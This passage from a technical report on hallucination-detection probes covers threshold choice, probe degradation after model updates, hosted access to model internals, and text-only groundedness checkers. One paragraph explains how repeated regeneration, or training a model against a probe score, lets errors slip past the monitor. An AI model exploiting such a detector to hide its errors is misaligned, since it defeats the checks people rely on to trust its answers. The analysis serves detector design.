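Suppose a model writes 1,000 checkable statements, of which 50 are hallucinated, and a probe has an AUROC of 0.90. If the probe's scores for correct and hallucinated statements follow normal distributions with equal spread, as assumed in the table, its recall is 70% at a 10% false positive rate. This is close to what the best entity probes achieved on long answers.

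| False positive rate | False alarms | Hallucinations caught, of 50 | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 35 | 27% |
| 3% | 29 | 24 | 45% |
| 1% | 10 | 15 | 62% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 5 | 84% |

The best row depends on who is using the detector. A publisher who checks every statement before printing might accept 95 false alarms to find 35 errors, but users of a general chatbot would probably start to ignore warnings that are wrong three times out of four.

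False alarms also accumulate within an answer. If an answer contains 30 correct names and dates, and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

At a 10% false positive rate, it is 96%. A provider that highlights individual details therefore needs a much stricter threshold than one that gives a single score for each answer.

Customers can choose their own thresholds if the score is a well-calibrated probability. Let p be the probability that a statement is hallucinated, A the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed error. A warning is worthwhile when

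p > A / (A + M)

A law firm might consider an invented citation 19 times as bad as an unnecessary check, so it should set the threshold at 5%, while someone who considers the two equally bad should set it at 50%. Neither threshold is suitable for uncalibrated scores, such as those of Llama-2-7B's judge-trained probes. A provider with such a probe could instead publish the false positive rate and recall at several thresholds for each kind of task.

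Kramár and colleagues chose one threshold for all users. They weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are very rare and false alarms would affect many legitimate users. A hallucination detector that only displays a warning does less harm when it is wrong than a filter that blocks a request, so a provider could choose a threshold that allows more false alarms.

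The interface also has to define what each warning covers. People often disagree about where an error begins and ends. Belikova and Rykov compared each annotator's highlights with the majority view of the others on 154 English answers. Agreement scored 0.29 out of 1 when phrases had to match exactly and 0.65 when partial overlap counted. A highlight can therefore direct a user to the right sentence, but its exact boundaries are unreliable.

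### After a model update

Providers regularly retrain their models, and a probe trained on the old hidden states may stop working. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested safety probes on several open models before and after changes to the models. Quantisation mostly left the probes intact, but fine-tuning often degraded them. Probes for private information degraded most, while probes for whether a model would refuse a request were fairly stable.

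Updating a model can substantially degrade probes trained on it. Bakker and Louizos trained ordinary probes on Qwen2.5-3B, then fine-tuned the model to refuse harmful requests. The probes lost 8 to 10 points of AUROC, while probes based on angles to anchor examples lost less than 5. But the reward probes of Prasad and colleagues still worked on their retrained Gemma, so not every update does this much damage.

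Even when a probe still ranks statements correctly, its threshold may need to change. If an update raises every score by half a standard deviation, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the false positive rate of the probe in the worked example rises from 1% to 3.4%. The 950 correct statements then produce 32 false alarms instead of 10.

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies this problem in probes that flag prompts. Safety fine-tuning shifted false positive rates more than a similar amount of general fine-tuning did. The shift is not always large, since the rate at the old threshold changed by less than a factor of two when Qwen2.5-7B became Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

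Repairing a detector after a model update may not require new labels. Duan realigned the new model's hidden states with the old ones using unlabelled examples, which fixed every probe that needed repair. This might not be enough for hallucination detectors, because an update can teach a model new facts or make it forget old ones, so the same statement may have a different risk of being hallucinated afterwards. A provider would still need some freshly labelled answers to check the repaired detector.

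Customers who train their own probes on returned hidden states also may not know when the model has changed. A routing service could substitute a different model, and the old probe would not work on its hidden states. Each response should identify the exact model version. Customers currently have to trust that label, but PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing FlashProve, a system for cryptographically proving which model produced an answer.

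### What hosts offered in December 2026

In early December 2026, most public examples of these offers involved open models. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service funded by the US National Science Foundation, gives researchers free remote access to the internals of models such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Researchers can save or change hidden states while the model runs. NDIF's *Get Started* contrasts this with ordinary commercial interfaces, which don't give users access to internals.

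In December 2024, Goodfire launched Ember, a commercial service of this kind, which it called the first hosted interface for studying a model's internals. Ember returned sparse autoencoder features for two Llama models rather than raw hidden states, and customers could train classifiers on those features. In one demonstration, a decision tree with three features classified the sentiment of financial news with 75% accuracy. According to AI Engineer, a conference where Goodfire demonstrated Ember, the company withdrew the interface in February 2026.

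IBM distributes detectors with its open models. IBM Research's *Building AI more like software* describes sets of LoRA adapters for the Granite 4.1 models, including one that detects hallucinations and one that estimates certainty. Anyone who hosts a Granite model can turn on these adapters and return the results to users. The adapters leave the base model's weights unchanged, which avoids the side effects that Obeso and colleagues had to control with a penalty.

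IBM's certainty adapter is a distilled detector. According to IBM Research's *Granite 3.2 8B Instruct*, the page for an earlier experimental version, the adapter learned to imitate a separate calibration method. It outputs one of ten values, which is precise enough for a coloured label but too coarse for the strictest thresholds in the table of false alarms. IBM did not recommend the experimental version for real deployments.

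A small vendor, Geodesia AI, comes closest to returning a hallucination score based on the model's internals. Its *Evaluate Endpoint* lists a combined hallucination score with the contribution of each signal, a probability that an answer without a source is made up, and a measure of drift across the model's layers. The customer hosts the software, so it doesn't help someone who can reach a model only through another company's interface.

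These examples don't rule out private agreements between a closed-model provider and a large customer.

### Reasons for and against exposing internals

Access to hidden states would be most useful to customers with unusual data. Detectors often fail on new tasks and languages, and a provider can't label examples for every customer's work. A hospital could use hidden states to train a probe on its own corrected reports. Outside researchers could also use them to check a provider's accuracy claims. Bau Lab's *NDIF resilient ecosystem* makes a similar case for research access, which lets people study a very large model without holding a copy of its weights.

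The main objection to exposing hidden states is that they reveal a lot about the model. The last layer's hidden state determines the model's logits, which can reveal details of its design. Access to thousands of hidden-state values per token would also help a competitor imitate the model far more than text alone. Hidden states encode the user's text too, so anyone who stores them must protect them as carefully as the original conversation.

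Safety is another concern. Goodfire's *Our approach to safety* explains that the company removed features related to harmful or explicit content from its interface, considered requests from safety researchers individually, and monitored what users sent and received.

A single score reveals much less, but users can optimise against it, even without meaning to. Suppose a probe catches 72% of wrong answers, and a customer regenerates each flagged answer until one passes. If the model is wrong every time and the checks are independent, the chance that a wrong answer passes within three attempts is

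1 − 0.72³ ≈ 63%

The chance of passing on the first attempt is only 28%, so a pass after several retries is much weaker evidence. Training a model to lower the score carries a greater risk, because training can favour errors the probe misses. A provider can limit both problems by restricting repeated checks and testing a sample of passed answers with a method that customers can't query.

A provider may also have a commercial reason to withhold scores, since they would let customers estimate how often its product is wrong.

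As a compromise that preserves most of the benefit, the provider could train a probe on labelled answers uploaded by customers and return only the probe's scores. Fitting a linear probe takes little computation, and the hidden states would never leave the provider's servers. Customers would still have to trust the provider's test results or hold back some labelled answers to check them.

### Checkers that use only text

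A third party that checks only the text needs no cooperation from the provider. The usual method compares each claim with a source document. Liyan Tang, Philippe Laban and Greg Durrett released an early distilled example, MiniCheck, in 2024. They used GPT-4 to generate training examples of supported and unsupported claims, then trained much smaller models to tell them apart. The idea is the same as distilling a judge into a probe, but the student takes text as input instead of hidden states, so it works on any model's answers.

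Granite Guardian is a more recent text-only checker. IBM reported that it ranked in the top three on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard as of October 2, 2025. It can return just a score, or it can write out its reasoning first, which takes more computation. Customers can define their own criteria for a bad answer.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have sold similar checks, usually called grounding or groundedness checks, through their cloud services. The customer sends an answer with the source text it should follow and receives a score or a list of unsupported passages. A third party could also take the same inputs and run them through an observer model with a probe.

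These checkers take much more compute than a probe because they have to process the source as well as the answer. If an answer has ten sentences and its source has 8,000 tokens, a checker that tests one sentence at a time processes over 80,000 tokens. A probe on the model that wrote the answer reuses hidden states the model has already computed.

Most of these checkers need a source, which is the greater limitation. Belikova and Rykov distinguish between claims that the available evidence supports, contradicts, or leaves undetermined. If a user asks a chatbot about a historical figure without supplying a document, every claim in the answer is undetermined. If the user supplies a document that is wrong, an answer faithful to it will pass despite being false.

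A detector with access to the model can still need source passages. In *A Library of LLM Intrinsics* (2025), which describes earlier Granite adapters, the hallucination detector needs supplied passages, and only the certainty score works without them. A customer with no source can search the web for one, but then pays for the search on every answer.
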